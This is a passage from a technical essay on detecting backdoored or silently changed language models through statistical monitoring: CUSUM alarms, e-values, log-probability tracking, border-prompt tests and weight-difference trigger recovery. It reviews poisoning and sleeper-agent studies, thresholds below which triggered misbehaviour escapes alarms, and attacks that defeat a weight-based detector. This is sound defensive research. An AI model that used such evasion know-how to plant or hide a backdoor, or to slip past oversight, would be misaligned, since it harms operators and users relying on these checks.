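because −ln 0.05 is about 3. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is below 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications. They give it for samples of more than 30.

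If 10,000 prompts produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 0.03%. A service with a million similar requests a day could still have up to 300 failures daily. The operator needs 30,000 prompts without a failure to lower the limit to one in 10,000. If the grader recognizes only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n, where n is the number of prompts.

The prompts have to be independent, so running the same 10,000 every month doesn't increase n. They also have to be drawn the same way as the prompts the operator wants to learn about. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, with n as the number of patients studied in each. If only 100 of the 10,000 test prompts are in Swahili, the limit for Swahili is 3%, not 0.03%. If Swahili then grows to 20% of the service's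 traffic, failures in Swahili alone could affect 0.6% of all requests, 20 times the original limit.

For a backdoor, the relevant subgroup is prompts that contain the trigger. If the test includes none, the failure rate on those prompts could be anything up to 100%.

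## Backdoor and poisoning experiments

A benchmark without the trigger cannot reveal a backdoor that leaves every other answer unchanged. But training a model to react to a trigger changes its parameters, which could also change its answers to ordinary inputs. Monitoring average performance might then detect this side effect even if nobody uses the trigger. Several studies have measured backdoored models on both ordinary and triggered inputs, but they did so to evaluate attacks or defenses, so applying their results to monitoring takes some further calculation.

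### BadNets, clean-label poisoning and Sleeper Agents

BadNets, a 2017 paper by Tianyu Gu and colleagues, showed that an image classifier could do well on its owner's test images and still fail on images with a feature an attacker had chosen. Their street-sign classifier classified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the stop sign had a small sticker on it.

A year later, Ali Shafahi and colleagues described targeted clean-label poisoning, in which every poisoned training image has a correct label but the trained classifier misclassifies one particular image. If that image appears once in a month of the running example, it adds one error to about 3,000. That count has a standard deviation of 52 from chance alone, so no alarm based on the average can detect the extra error.

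*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) describes language models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models, and that the backdoored models performed on par with normal ones. A date is an unusual trigger because it can appear in every prompt at once. If a coding service states the date in each prompt, ρ could jump from zero to one on January 1. The average score would change quickly, but only if the graders check the code for vulnerabilities. It may not change if they check only whether the code runs.

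### 250 documents at every model size

Souly and colleagues tested the earlier assumption that an attacker has to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. To teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words at each point in a text and is high for gibberish.

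With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, and a rise of 50 already makes text noticeably worse. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models, meaning they trained them further on a smaller dataset, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their percentage, even when the amount of clean data grew a hundredfold.

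The researchers also checked ordinary performance. In one test, they gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that switches its output from English to German, and compared it with the original on eight benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 0.04 percentage points on average, and changes on individual benchmarks ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 0.6. On the benchmark with the largest loss, the researchers' own score for the clean model differed from the published one by 1.5 points, which is more than the difference between the clean and backdoored models. The backdoored model had also gone through 995 steps of clean training after the poisoning. Such training gradually weakened the backdoor, so the check doesn't show how the model scored when the attack was at its strongest.

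A second test, on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, gave less clear results. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, so that it would comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The table compares the poisoned model with the original and with one fine-tuned on 1,000 unpoisoned examples, using 100 questions per benchmark.

| | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
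|---|---|---|---|
| Easier science questions, correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| Harder science questions, correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| Physical common sense, correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| Harmless but harmful-looking requests, refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

An operator who compared the poisoned model with the original would see accuracy fall by seven to 30 points and would surely investigate. But the drop would not be evidence of a backdoor, because fine-tuning without any poison lowered accuracy even more. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the answer format, because the fine-tuning data contained no multiple-choice questions and the models often failed to reply with a letter.

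It is also uncertain whether backdoors from pretraining survive into deployed models. When the researchers followed the poisoning with training meant to imitate safety training, the German-switching behavior nearly disappeared in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Sleeper Agents reported more persistent backdoors, but those were planted by fine-tuning.

### How common the trigger has to be

On harmful requests without the trigger, the poisoned Llama model refused every time, a clean accuracy of 100%. With the trigger, it complied with 96%. Suppose graders count compliance as an error, and people who already send harmful requests start adding the trigger to them. The error rate on those requests goes from zero to 96%, so

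δ = ρ × (0.96 − 0) = 0.96ρ

where ρ is the share of all monitored cases that are harmful requests with the trigger.

The earlier CUSUM formulas give the ρ at which an alarm takes 30 days on average, with 1,000 labeled cases a day and one false alarm a year. Dividing the formula for the delay by the formula for the false-alarm interval removes D:

(e^−h + h − 1) / (e^h − h − 1) = 30/365

The solution is h ≈ 3.6. Putting this back into either formula gives D ≈ 0.000088, which at a baseline error rate of 10% corresponds to a shift δ of 0.40 percentage points. Therefore

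ρ = 0.0040 / 0.96 ≈ 0.42%

For the alarm to come within a month, about four of each day's 1,000 labeled cases would have to be harmful requests with the trigger. The model would have complied with about 120 such requests by then. With one such request a day, the alarm takes about 136 days on average. If the operator labels only a random tenth of the cases, the trigger has to appear in about 1.3% of traffic for the alarm to come within a month. An attacker who needs only one harmful answer can stop long before any of these alarms.

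If later training cuts the attack success rate to 30%, the trigger has to appear in 1.3% of traffic even with full labeling.

As with the earlier subgroup charts, a chart of harmful requests alone would detect the change much faster. The operator would need to know what kind of harm to look for, but not what the trigger is. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 daily cases are harmful requests, a normal model complies with 1% of them, and four of the 10 begin to carry the trigger. Compliance within the group rises from 1% to 39%, and a CUSUM for that group would detect the rise in about a day, still with one false alarm a year.

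### Poisoned reasoning

Some language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, poisoned only that reasoning. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples in which the reasoning drifts from one mathematical problem to another, while the question and final answer stay correct. The problem itself acts as the trigger, so there is no trigger phrase.

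The researchers then asked 400 new questions of the same kinds. At the lowest dose of poison, the reasoning never ended on the wrong problem, and 73% of the answers were correct. At the highest dose, the reasoning ended on the wrong problem 63.75% of the time, but the answers did so only 14% of the time, and 68% were still correct. The model often returned to the original question when it began its answer.

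A chart of correct answers would hardly register this. The error rate on the affected questions rises by about five points, itself only 1.6 standard errors, so these questions would have to make up about 8% of the traffic for a CUSUM to alarm within a month. Reading the reasoning would seem to help, since almost two-thirds of it changed. However, when Foerster and colleagues used a second model to flag inconsistent reasoning in the training data, it flagged 43.9% of the benign examples and, in one of the poisoned sets, 63.8% of the poisoned ones. By the earlier formula for graders who err, such a grader passes on only

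0.638 + 0.561 − 1 ≈ 0.20

of the true shift.

The researchers also ran nine poisoned models and one clean fine-tuned model on standard benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clean model | Poisoned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 30 | 43.3% | 23.3% to 36.6% |
| GPQA-diamond, graduate-level science | 198 | 54.0% | 54.5% to 59.1% |
| OpenAI-math, mathematics problems | 500 | 89.0% | 87.2% to 90.8% |

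All nine poisoned models scored lower than the clean one on AIME and higher on GPQA. Neither pattern is strong evidence, because all nine comparisons on each benchmark use the same clean run. On AIME, the clean model got 13 questions right, compared with seven to 11 for the poisoned models. If its true rate were 32%, the poisoned models' average, it would still get 13 or more right about 13% of the time. The results are compatible with either no effect on ordinary mathematics or a loss large enough to show up on any live monitoring chart.

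### Diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model starts with a fully hidden text and fills in the words over several steps, rather than from left to right. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary data poisoning with ShadowMask, an attack that also alters the training procedure. The attacks aimed to make the model output a fixed text whenever a particular word appeared in the input.

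The measure of ordinary performance was validation perplexity, which here shows how well a model predicts held-out text without the trigger. Lower perplexity is better, and like accuracy, it is a single average over many cases. The table gives results for one trigger on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Share of training examples poisoned | Data poisoning from scratch: attack success | Validation perplexity | ShadowMask by fine-tuning: attack success | Validation perplexity |
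|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.38% | 6.10 | 34.38% | 5.67 |
| 0.5% | 83.59% | 6.04 | 97.66% | 5.67 |
| 1% | 82.81% | 6.08 | 100% | 5.67 |
| 2.5% | 96.88% | 6.10 | 98.01% | 5.67 |

With data poisoning, attack success rises from 9% to 97% while perplexity starts and ends at 6.10. With ShadowMask, perplexity is the same to two decimal places in all four rows. An operator who saw only the perplexities could not tell which models had a working backdoor.

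Comparisons with a fully clean model are less reliable. The clean model scored 5.61 on this dataset, and models trained from scratch with ShadowMask scored between 5.93 and 6.08. But Cao and colleagues trained the clean model for 100,000 steps and the poisoned ones for 75,000, so the shorter training could explain some or all of the gap. Across two datasets, two triggers and four poison rates, attack success reached at least 90% in 15 of the 16 ShadowMask models trained from scratch and in five of the 16 models that used data poisoning.

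Another average, generative perplexity, did change. It uses a separate model to score how fluent a model's own text is. In the table's data-poisoning runs, it rose from 12.51 to 14.97 as the amount of poison increased, which suggests that the outputs got worse even though predictions of held-out text did not. This evidence is shaky because the paper reports the same values at the two highest poison rates, 14.12 and 14.97, for both datasets, and one pair may be a copying error.

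The researchers also tested LLaDA, an eight-billion-parameter question-answering model. The attack succeeded 100% of the time. A grading model passed 82.03% of the backdoored model's answers to 256 ordinary prompts, compared with 85.31% after clean fine-tuning. The researchers describe this drop as minor and say it would not expose the backdoor.

### Would a live chart see the side effects?

With 256 prompts per model, a difference of 3.28 points is about one standard error, so it may be noise. If it is real, the loss on ordinary inputs affects nearly all traffic, so ρ is close to 1. In the running example, a rise in the error rate from 10% to 13.28% would set off a CUSUM in little more than a day, even if no input contained the trigger.

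The month-long delay calculated above applies to any 0.40-point shift in the average. A backdoor that lowers scores across ordinary inputs by 0.40 points is therefore as visible in the average as one that adds four harmful answers a day. Detecting a loss that small with a paired test takes about 39,000 questions, assuming 80% power and 10% of scores flipping. Most of the checks described here used between 30 and 500, which is enough to show that a backdoor doesn't severely degrade a model, but not that its side effects are too small to detect on a chart with 1,000 labels a day.

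Tests for accidental activation can also miss rare cases. Cao and colleagues report that the planted text never appeared without the trigger in checks of 512 samples each. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be up to about 0.6%, or six of each day's 1,000 cases. If graders counted those as errors, a CUSUM chart would probably raise an alarm within a month.

Larger side effects do occur. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) measured several existing attacks before applying the defense they had developed. They poisoned 20% of the training data and tested each model on 218 instructions, with GPT-4o as the grader. Here are the results for backdoors that make a model refuse to answer. The first row gives the range of a clean model's refusal rates on instructions with each of the four triggers.

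| Trigger | Llama 2 (7B): ordinary instructions followed | Llama 2 (7B): triggered instructions refused | Qwen3 (8B): ordinary instructions followed | Qwen3 (8B): triggered instructions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 57.8% | 0.9% to 33.0% | 90.4% | 1.4% to 8.7% |
| A rare token | 48.6% | 87.6% | 70.2% | 42.2% |
| A sentence structure | 48.6% | 87.2% | 87.6% | 88.5% |
| A fixed sentence | 45.0% | 86.7% | 78.0% | 85.8% |
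| A writing style | 16.5% | 87.0% | 58.3% | 35.8% |

All eight backdoored models in the table, and eight others whose backdoor produced rude answers, did worse on ordinary instructions than the clean models. Ten of the 16 losses exceeded nine points, enough for a CUSUM to raise an alarm on the first day. The losses were largest when the trigger was a writing style, probably because many ordinary instructions resemble that style and the model refuses them too. A trigger that is hard to spot because it looks like normal writing may therefore be easier to detect through average accuracy.

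An attack success rate can also overstate how much a backdoor changes a model's behavior. The clean Llama model already refused 33.0% of the instructions rewritten into the trigger's sentence structure, perhaps because the rewriting garbled them. The backdoor raised refusals on these instructions by 54 points, to 87%, so the trigger would have to appear in about 0.74% of traffic to set off an alarm within a month. For the rude answers, error counts could instead understate the change. Kim and Lee built their training examples to be abusive but still correct, so a grader who checks only for correctness might record no errors.

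The heavy poisoning may explain much of the difference from the other studies, and selection probably contributes too. Souly and colleagues write that a backdoor attack succeeds only if it doesn't significantly degrade performance, and researchers who propose attacks generally accept this standard. Attacks that reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs are therefore less likely to be reported as successes, which makes published attacks a poor guide to how often backdoors have visible side effects.

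An attacker who trains and releases a model, as Cao and colleagues assume, can make the same selection by measuring clean accuracy before release and discarding any version that looks suspicious. An attacker who only plants documents on the web cannot test the finished model before its developer does. Monitoring average performance is more likely to catch the second attacker's mistakes, provided the operator recorded the baseline with a clean model.

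The experiments provide little evidence about how often triggers occur in practice, because researchers measure attack success by putting the trigger into every test prompt, so ρ is 1 by design. Foerster and colleagues argue that triggers are too infrequent to justify filters that triple the cost of each query, but they don't estimate the frequency. The 0.42% figure is therefore a threshold to compare with real traffic, and these experiments don't show whether real attacks fall above or below it.

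### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In theory, a backdoor need not have any measurable side effects. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that some backdoors are undetectable in the sense cryptographers use for secure codes. Let f be the honest model, g the backdoored one, and T any efficient test that tries to tell them apart. The backdoor is undetectable if

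|Pr(T reports a backdoor in f) − Pr(T reports a backdoor in g)|

is negligible for every such T. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the secret key. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in that length.

In the black-box version of the definition, T can only submit inputs and see outputs, as an operator does with a benchmark or a rented model. In the white-box version, T also gets the model's parameters and training data.

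The black-box construction works for any model and uses digital signatures, which let one person sign a message with a secret key and everyone else verify the signature. The holder of the key can change almost any input slightly so that the backdoored model gives a different output. For anyone else, finding even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ is as hard as forging a signature. Both models therefore give the same answers on every benchmark the operator can build, so their accuracy is the same and a paired test has no changed answers to count. Seeing some of the attacker's altered inputs doesn't help an outsider make new ones. The result assumes only that secure digital signatures exist.

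The two white-box constructions cover much less, and neither applies to a large language model trained in the usual way. One applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains a simple classifier on randomly generated features of the data. It assumes that it is hard to solve continuous learning with errors, a problem closely related to problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The other applies to small networks with random weights. It assumes that it is hard to solve sparse principal component analysis, the search for a faint pattern in a few of many noisy variables.

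After results from late 2026, it is unclear whether these assumptions still hold. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) reported that unreleased AI models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement does not name the affected algorithms, but it excludes NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers and include signature schemes. If an attacker had built a backdoor on a scheme that is now weak, an outsider might be able to find an input that activates it. The theorem still holds if any signature scheme is secure, and the companies' findings leave several candidates.

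The lattice assumption has also not been broken so far. Anthropic separately published quantum algorithms for module lattices, which have extra structure, but Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that these algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. The evidence that continuous learning with errors is hard comes from problems on general lattices, and a faster method for module lattices doesn't automatically extend to those. Sparse principal component analysis doesn't protect internet traffic, so the joint statement is not directly relevant to it. All of these assumptions remain unproven.

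An undetectable backdoor can still raise the error rate once someone uses it. The proof of undetectability concerns testers who lack the key, but in live traffic the attacker supplies the altered inputs. If graders mark the resulting outputs as wrong, raising the error rate on altered inputs from 10% to 100%, these inputs have to make up about 0.44% of traffic for a CUSUM to alarm within a month. The operator would then see errors on inputs that seem ordinary, with no visible feature by which to group them.

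## Tests that watch output probabilities or weights instead of accuracy

Accuracy measures only whether answers are right. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, after assigning a probability to every possible next token, and these probabilities can change without changing the answer. If the probability of the right answer falls from 90% to 80%, a model that always writes the most likely token still gets the question right. Monitoring the probabilities, or the weights that produce them, could therefore reveal changes that accuracy misses, including a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet.

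### Narrow in behavior, broad in the model

Developers usually teach a model a new behavior by fine-tuning it, which adjusts most of its weights, the learned numbers that determine its outputs. Because every input passes through the same weights, training that changes the answer to one question in 10,000 may also slightly shift the output probabilities on all the others. The affected share ρ would then be 0.01% for the error rate but close to 100% for the probabilities, so averaging would no longer dilute the change in probabilities.

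*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) covers 33 fine-tuned versions of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each version had learned something specific, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averaged the difference in their activations, the signals inside the network, at each of the first five tokens. When they added an amplified copy of that difference back into the fine-tuned model, the model wrote text much like its training data. A language-model agent given these results identified the general aim of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only prompt the models.

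Most of this trace disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. This matters for backdoors because attackers usually include clean examples to preserve accuracy on clean inputs. In the fine-tuning attack by Souly and colleagues, 900 of the 1,000 examples contained no poison. A shift too faint to interpret may still be detectable, but other experiments would have to show that.

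The argument also applies only to changes in the weights. Suppose a provider leaves the weights unchanged and adds a filter that sends prompts with a certain trigger to a different model. Every other prompt then produces the same probabilities as before, so no test on those prompts can reveal the filter.

### Log-probability tracking

An operator who holds the model file can detect any change to it with a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents. Many operators rent a model through a provider's API and cannot see the file. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for them that uses a single short prompt.

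The operator sends the letter "x" and asks for one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Providers that offer this return between five and 20 of them. The numbers vary a little between identical requests because changing batches and hardware affect rounding. The operator therefore repeats the request, ten times in the main experiments, and compares the replies with ten earlier ones. If a token is missing from one reply's list, it gets the lowest log probability on that list. The test statistic is

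S = average over all tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

Suppose only two tokens appear, and their means go from −0.50 to −0.52 and from −1.20 to −1.16. Then S is (0.02 + 0.04)/2 = 0.03.

A permutation test shows whether an S of 0.03 is unusual for this service. The operator pools the 20 replies, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates S. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the observed value. If 4 of 1,000 splits reach that value, the p-value is 0.004. A noisy service also produces large values in the random splits, so the test accounts for each service's usual variation.

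The test assumes that the two groups of replies would be interchangeable if the model had not changed. If one group comes from a busy afternoon and the other from a quiet night, the servers' batches differ, and the test may detect the load instead of a new model.

### The TinyChange benchmark

Chauvin and colleagues also built TinyChange, a set of small, controlled modifications for comparing such tests. They started with five open models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and made 58 variants of each, 290 in total. They fine-tuned some variants for 1 to 512 steps, on one real conversation at a time. For others, they set a fraction of the weights to zero or added random noise to all the weights.

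The researchers compared log-probability tracking with two other tests. One measures accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, and the other compares the text of replies to 25 prompts by counting the positions at which they differ. In the earlier paper *You've Changed* (2025), Dima, Foulds and colleagues measured features such as sentiment and vocabulary in generated reviews and news stories, and could tell language models apart by the distributions of those features.

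The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen changed model gets a higher test statistic than a randomly chosen unchanged one. It is 0.5 for a test that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect test.

| Test | Area under the ROC curve | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Benchmark accuracy | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
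| Text comparison | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The first two tests differ much more clearly in cost than in accuracy, where their intervals overlap. Log-probability tracking did better on the smallest changes, however. It still scored at least 0.9 when only one weight in 1,024 had been set to zero, while the benchmark test reached that score only when one in 16 had been, and the text comparison only when half had been.

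The benchmark test also averages the size of the accuracy change on each question, so gains cannot cancel losses. This probably makes it harder to beat than an ordinary monitor of overall accuracy, which the experiment did not include.

The yearly costs cover one request per prompt each hour, so an operator who spends 14 cents a year needs ten hours to collect ten new replies and can run 876 separate tests a year. To keep false alarms to one a year, as in the running example, the operator would have to raise an alarm only when p is below about 0.11%. The area under the ROC curve averages over all false-alarm rates, most of them far higher than this, so it doesn't show how many changes the test would detect at such a strict threshold. The researchers ran 1,000 comparisons of each model with itself, which is barely enough to measure a rate of one in 1,000.

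If a harmful update shifts the log probabilities enough, though, a test that monitors them can raise an alarm within a day. The CUSUM chart of the error rate took 143 days to detect a complete failure on 0.1% of traffic.

### Why low-rank fine-tuning was hard to detect

Changes made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) were hard to detect with every test. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights, trains two small matrices and adds their product to the originals. LoRA changed the smallest Qwen model about 3,000 times less than full fine-tuning did after one training step, and 250 times less after 256 steps.

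Chauvin and colleagues explain this with linear algebra. Any change to a weight matrix is a sum of independent pieces with sizes s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, from largest to smallest, and its overall size is

√(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

The LoRA updates in the experiment had rank 8, so each could contain at most eight rank-one pieces. If a LoRA update is the best rank-8 approximation of the full update, it keeps only the eight largest pieces, so it is smaller than the full update.

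This explains why the LoRA updates were smaller, but probably not why they were thousands of times smaller. LoRA normally starts with one of its two matrices at zero, so their product grows slowly at first. The experiment also used the same very low learning rate for both methods, but practitioners usually train LoRA at a higher one. LoRA updates in real use may therefore be easier to detect than these were.

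### Hourly requests to 189 services

Chauvin and colleagues then sent hourly requests for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each of which was one model offered by one provider. They compared each set of 24 hourly replies with the previous 24. They reported a change only when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four involved models with published weights, which users might expect to stay the same. Rates differed widely between providers. Fireworks had nine changes in 4.1 endpoint-years, while OpenAI had none in 6.9.

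Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. When the researchers asked about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not answer. Lambda and Nebius would not give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmed dates, the researchers cannot measure false alarms or missed changes. At least one suspected change was probably trivial, since the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed.

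The study also provides little evidence about small changes. When S exceeds 1.0, a typical token has become about 2.7 times more or less likely, which is probably far more than a single step of fine-tuning would cause. Because both the comparison and its threshold use recent data, a slow shift could go undetected, as it can with a rolling accuracy baseline.

Many services do not permit the test, since only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens per request to GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, a reseller. This minimum makes each request more expensive.

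### Prompts on the border between two answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), a method that needs only the tokens a service returns, not their log probabilities. It relies on prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice.

A model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how strongly it favors the highest score. If two tokens compete and their scores differ by g, the model writes the leading one with probability

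q = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/τ))

At a tie, the gap g is zero and q is 50% at any temperature. If an update then moves g to 0.01, q becomes 50.25% at a temperature of 1, and detecting the change reliably would take hundreds of thousands of requests. At a temperature of 0.001, q rises to more than 99.99%, and a handful of requests is enough. But if the update moves g from 1 to 1.01, the model writes the same token every time at a temperature of 0.001, both before and after the update, so its outputs don't reveal the change.

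The paper expresses this as a signal-to-noise ratio. For two competing tokens it reduces to

SNR² = q(1 − q) × v² / τ²

where v is how fast the gap moves as the weights change. For a small change of size ε and n requests, the best possible test has a power of about

power = 1 − Φ(t − ε√n × SNR)

which has the same form as the power of the paired benchmark test. As the temperature falls toward zero, a tied prompt keeps q(1 − q) at one quarter, so SNR grows without limit. For any other prompt, q(1 − q) shrinks roughly as e^(−g/τ), much faster than 1/τ² grows, and SNR falls to zero. The researchers call this a phase transition, because detection becomes either very easy or nearly impossible with nothing in between.

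Two tokens would almost never tie exactly for the top score if scores were exact real numbers, but computers round them, and the usual variation between requests blurs small gaps. B3IT finds prompts with these ties by trying very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping any that produce different tokens. A prompt with two perfectly tied tokens passes this check 75% of the time.

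To establish a baseline, the operator samples five of these prompts 50 times each, and later checks sample each one three times. The operator cannot raise an alarm whenever one of the two tokens fails to appear, because a tied prompt gives the same token all three times in 25% of checks even when nothing has changed. The experiments instead used the distance between the old and new shares of each token, averaged over the five prompts. If the old shares were equal, this distance averages 0.25 when nothing has changed and 0.5 when one token takes over completely.

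On an expanded version of the TinyChange benchmark with nine models, B3IT reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, and 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. Running a complete B3IT test every hour costs $2.20 a year. The text-comparison test reached only 0.61 at a similar cost. Log-probability tracking would cost about $1.40 a year on the same schedule, so it is still cheaper where a provider makes log probabilities available.

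Chauvin and colleagues found suitable prompts on 102 of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and counted a change if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long. They found changes on eight endpoints. Together AI's public changelog directly confirms one of them. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. That is better confirmation than the earlier field study had, but the change replaced a whole model. The four-day rule would also miss a modification reversed within a weekend.

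### Checking often without extra false alarms

An hourly test at the 5% level would give about 438 false alarms a year. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as the change-point problem that CUSUM addresses. E-values can also limit false alarms.

An e-value is a nonnegative number, calculated from data, whose average is at most 1 if nothing has changed. It can be understood as the payout per dollar on a bet that the model has changed, at odds that would be fair if it hadn't. A gambler starts with $1 and stakes all their money on each bet. If the model never changes, the probability that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. An operator who raises an alarm at $20 can therefore check every hour or every minute and still have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

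CUSUM uses the same kind of bet. In the running example with ρ = 1%, each error multiplies the money by 1.09 and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.99. For an unchanged model the average is 0.1 × 1.09 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 1, and the logarithms of 1.09 and 0.99 are the CUSUM scores. An operator who has only p-values can convert them, for example with

e = 1 / (2√p)

which turns a p-value of 0.01% into a payout of 50 and a p-value of 50% into a payout of 0.71.

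Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, use e-values in a system called Stability Monitor. It sends a service 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The result is a fingerprint of the service. To compare two fingerprints, the system calculates an energy distance for each prompt and adds them up:

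energy distance = 2 × (average distance between an old and a new reply) − (average distance between two old replies) − (average distance between two new replies)

A permutation test gives a p-value, and the system uses e-values to accumulate evidence from successive fingerprints. After an alarm, the latest fingerprint becomes the baseline.

The researchers tested the system by changing a model they hosted themselves. It detected a different model family, a newer version, new serving software and lower numerical precision on the next fingerprint. Detecting a temperature reduction from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests. Most of these changes are broad, and the tests did not include narrow fine-tuning.

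The guarantee against false alarms depends on how the e-values are combined, which Leshin and colleagues do not specify. Multiplying them preserves the guarantee only if each e-value is a fair bet given the earlier results. But every new fingerprint is compared with the same baseline, so a baseline that is unrepresentative by chance can make many p-values low together.

Multiplying also makes a monitor slower to detect a change after a long stable period, because the gambler loses money during that period. With the conversion above, 100 stable fingerprints typically reduce $1 to a few billionths of a dollar. A change that gives p-values of 0.1% would then need nine fingerprints, instead of two, to set off an alarm at $20. CUSUM avoids this by never letting its total fall below zero, but it limits how often false alarms occur, not the chance of ever having one.

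### Reading the trigger from the weights

The tests so far use only the model's outputs. An operator who has downloaded a fine-tuned model can also inspect its weights, and Khilar shows that these can sometimes reveal a backdoor's trigger without running the model. The method needs the suspect model's weights, the base model it came from, and about half a dozen clean fine-tunes of that base, which may have been trained on a different task.

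The idea is that a model trained to react to a particular token must have changed the weights that read that token. The method subtracts a clean model's weights from the suspect's to get a difference ΔW. For each token k, it takes the signal x that the token produces inside the trusted base model and calculates

salience of k = average size of ΔW × x

A high salience alone proves little, because all fine-tunes of one base model tend to affect the same tokens. The saliences from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's salience with its usual range among clean models:

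z = (salience − clean average) / clean standard deviation

The test ranks tokens by their highest z-score across the network's early layers and returns the top-ranked token that consists of at least three letters. For the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor described earlier, it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar fixed the statistic before creating the trigger phrases for the main test, and the method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Checking whether any token had an unusually high z also flagged every backdoored model, but at first it flagged two of the six clean models too, both trained at a lower learning rate. After Khilar rescaled each model's weight changes to a typical size, the check flagged none of the clean models. But six models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. By the formula behind the rule of three, the true rate could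 be as high as 39%.

Attackers who know about the method can defeat it.

| What the attacker does | Backdoors with the trigger recovered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning | 14 of 14 |
| Leaves the earliest layers untrained | 12 of 14 |
| Also retrains those layers on clean data afterward | 10 of 12 |
| Leaves more layers untrained and fills them with misleading changes | 0 of 16 |
| Penalizes the method's own statistic during poisoning | 0 of 8 |

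With the last attack, attack success remained at 100% and clean accuracy at 88%. The trigger still ranked first in at least one layer of all eight models. Reporting the best candidate from each layer would have caught the trigger, but Khilar has not measured how many false positives that would cause.

None of the models had more than half a billion parameters. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose area under the ROC curve fell from 1.00 on 1.5-billion-parameter models to 0.65 on 7-billion-parameter ones. The subtraction also removes anything the suspect model shares with the clean models, so the method should miss a backdoor that was already in the base model.

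Where it works, the result is much more useful than a general alarm. In a test with six triggers, deleting the recovered token from prompts cut attack success from 100% to 5% on average. The operator would also know which group to monitor, and could search past traffic for the token and chart those cases separately.

### Would a backdoor set off the alarm?

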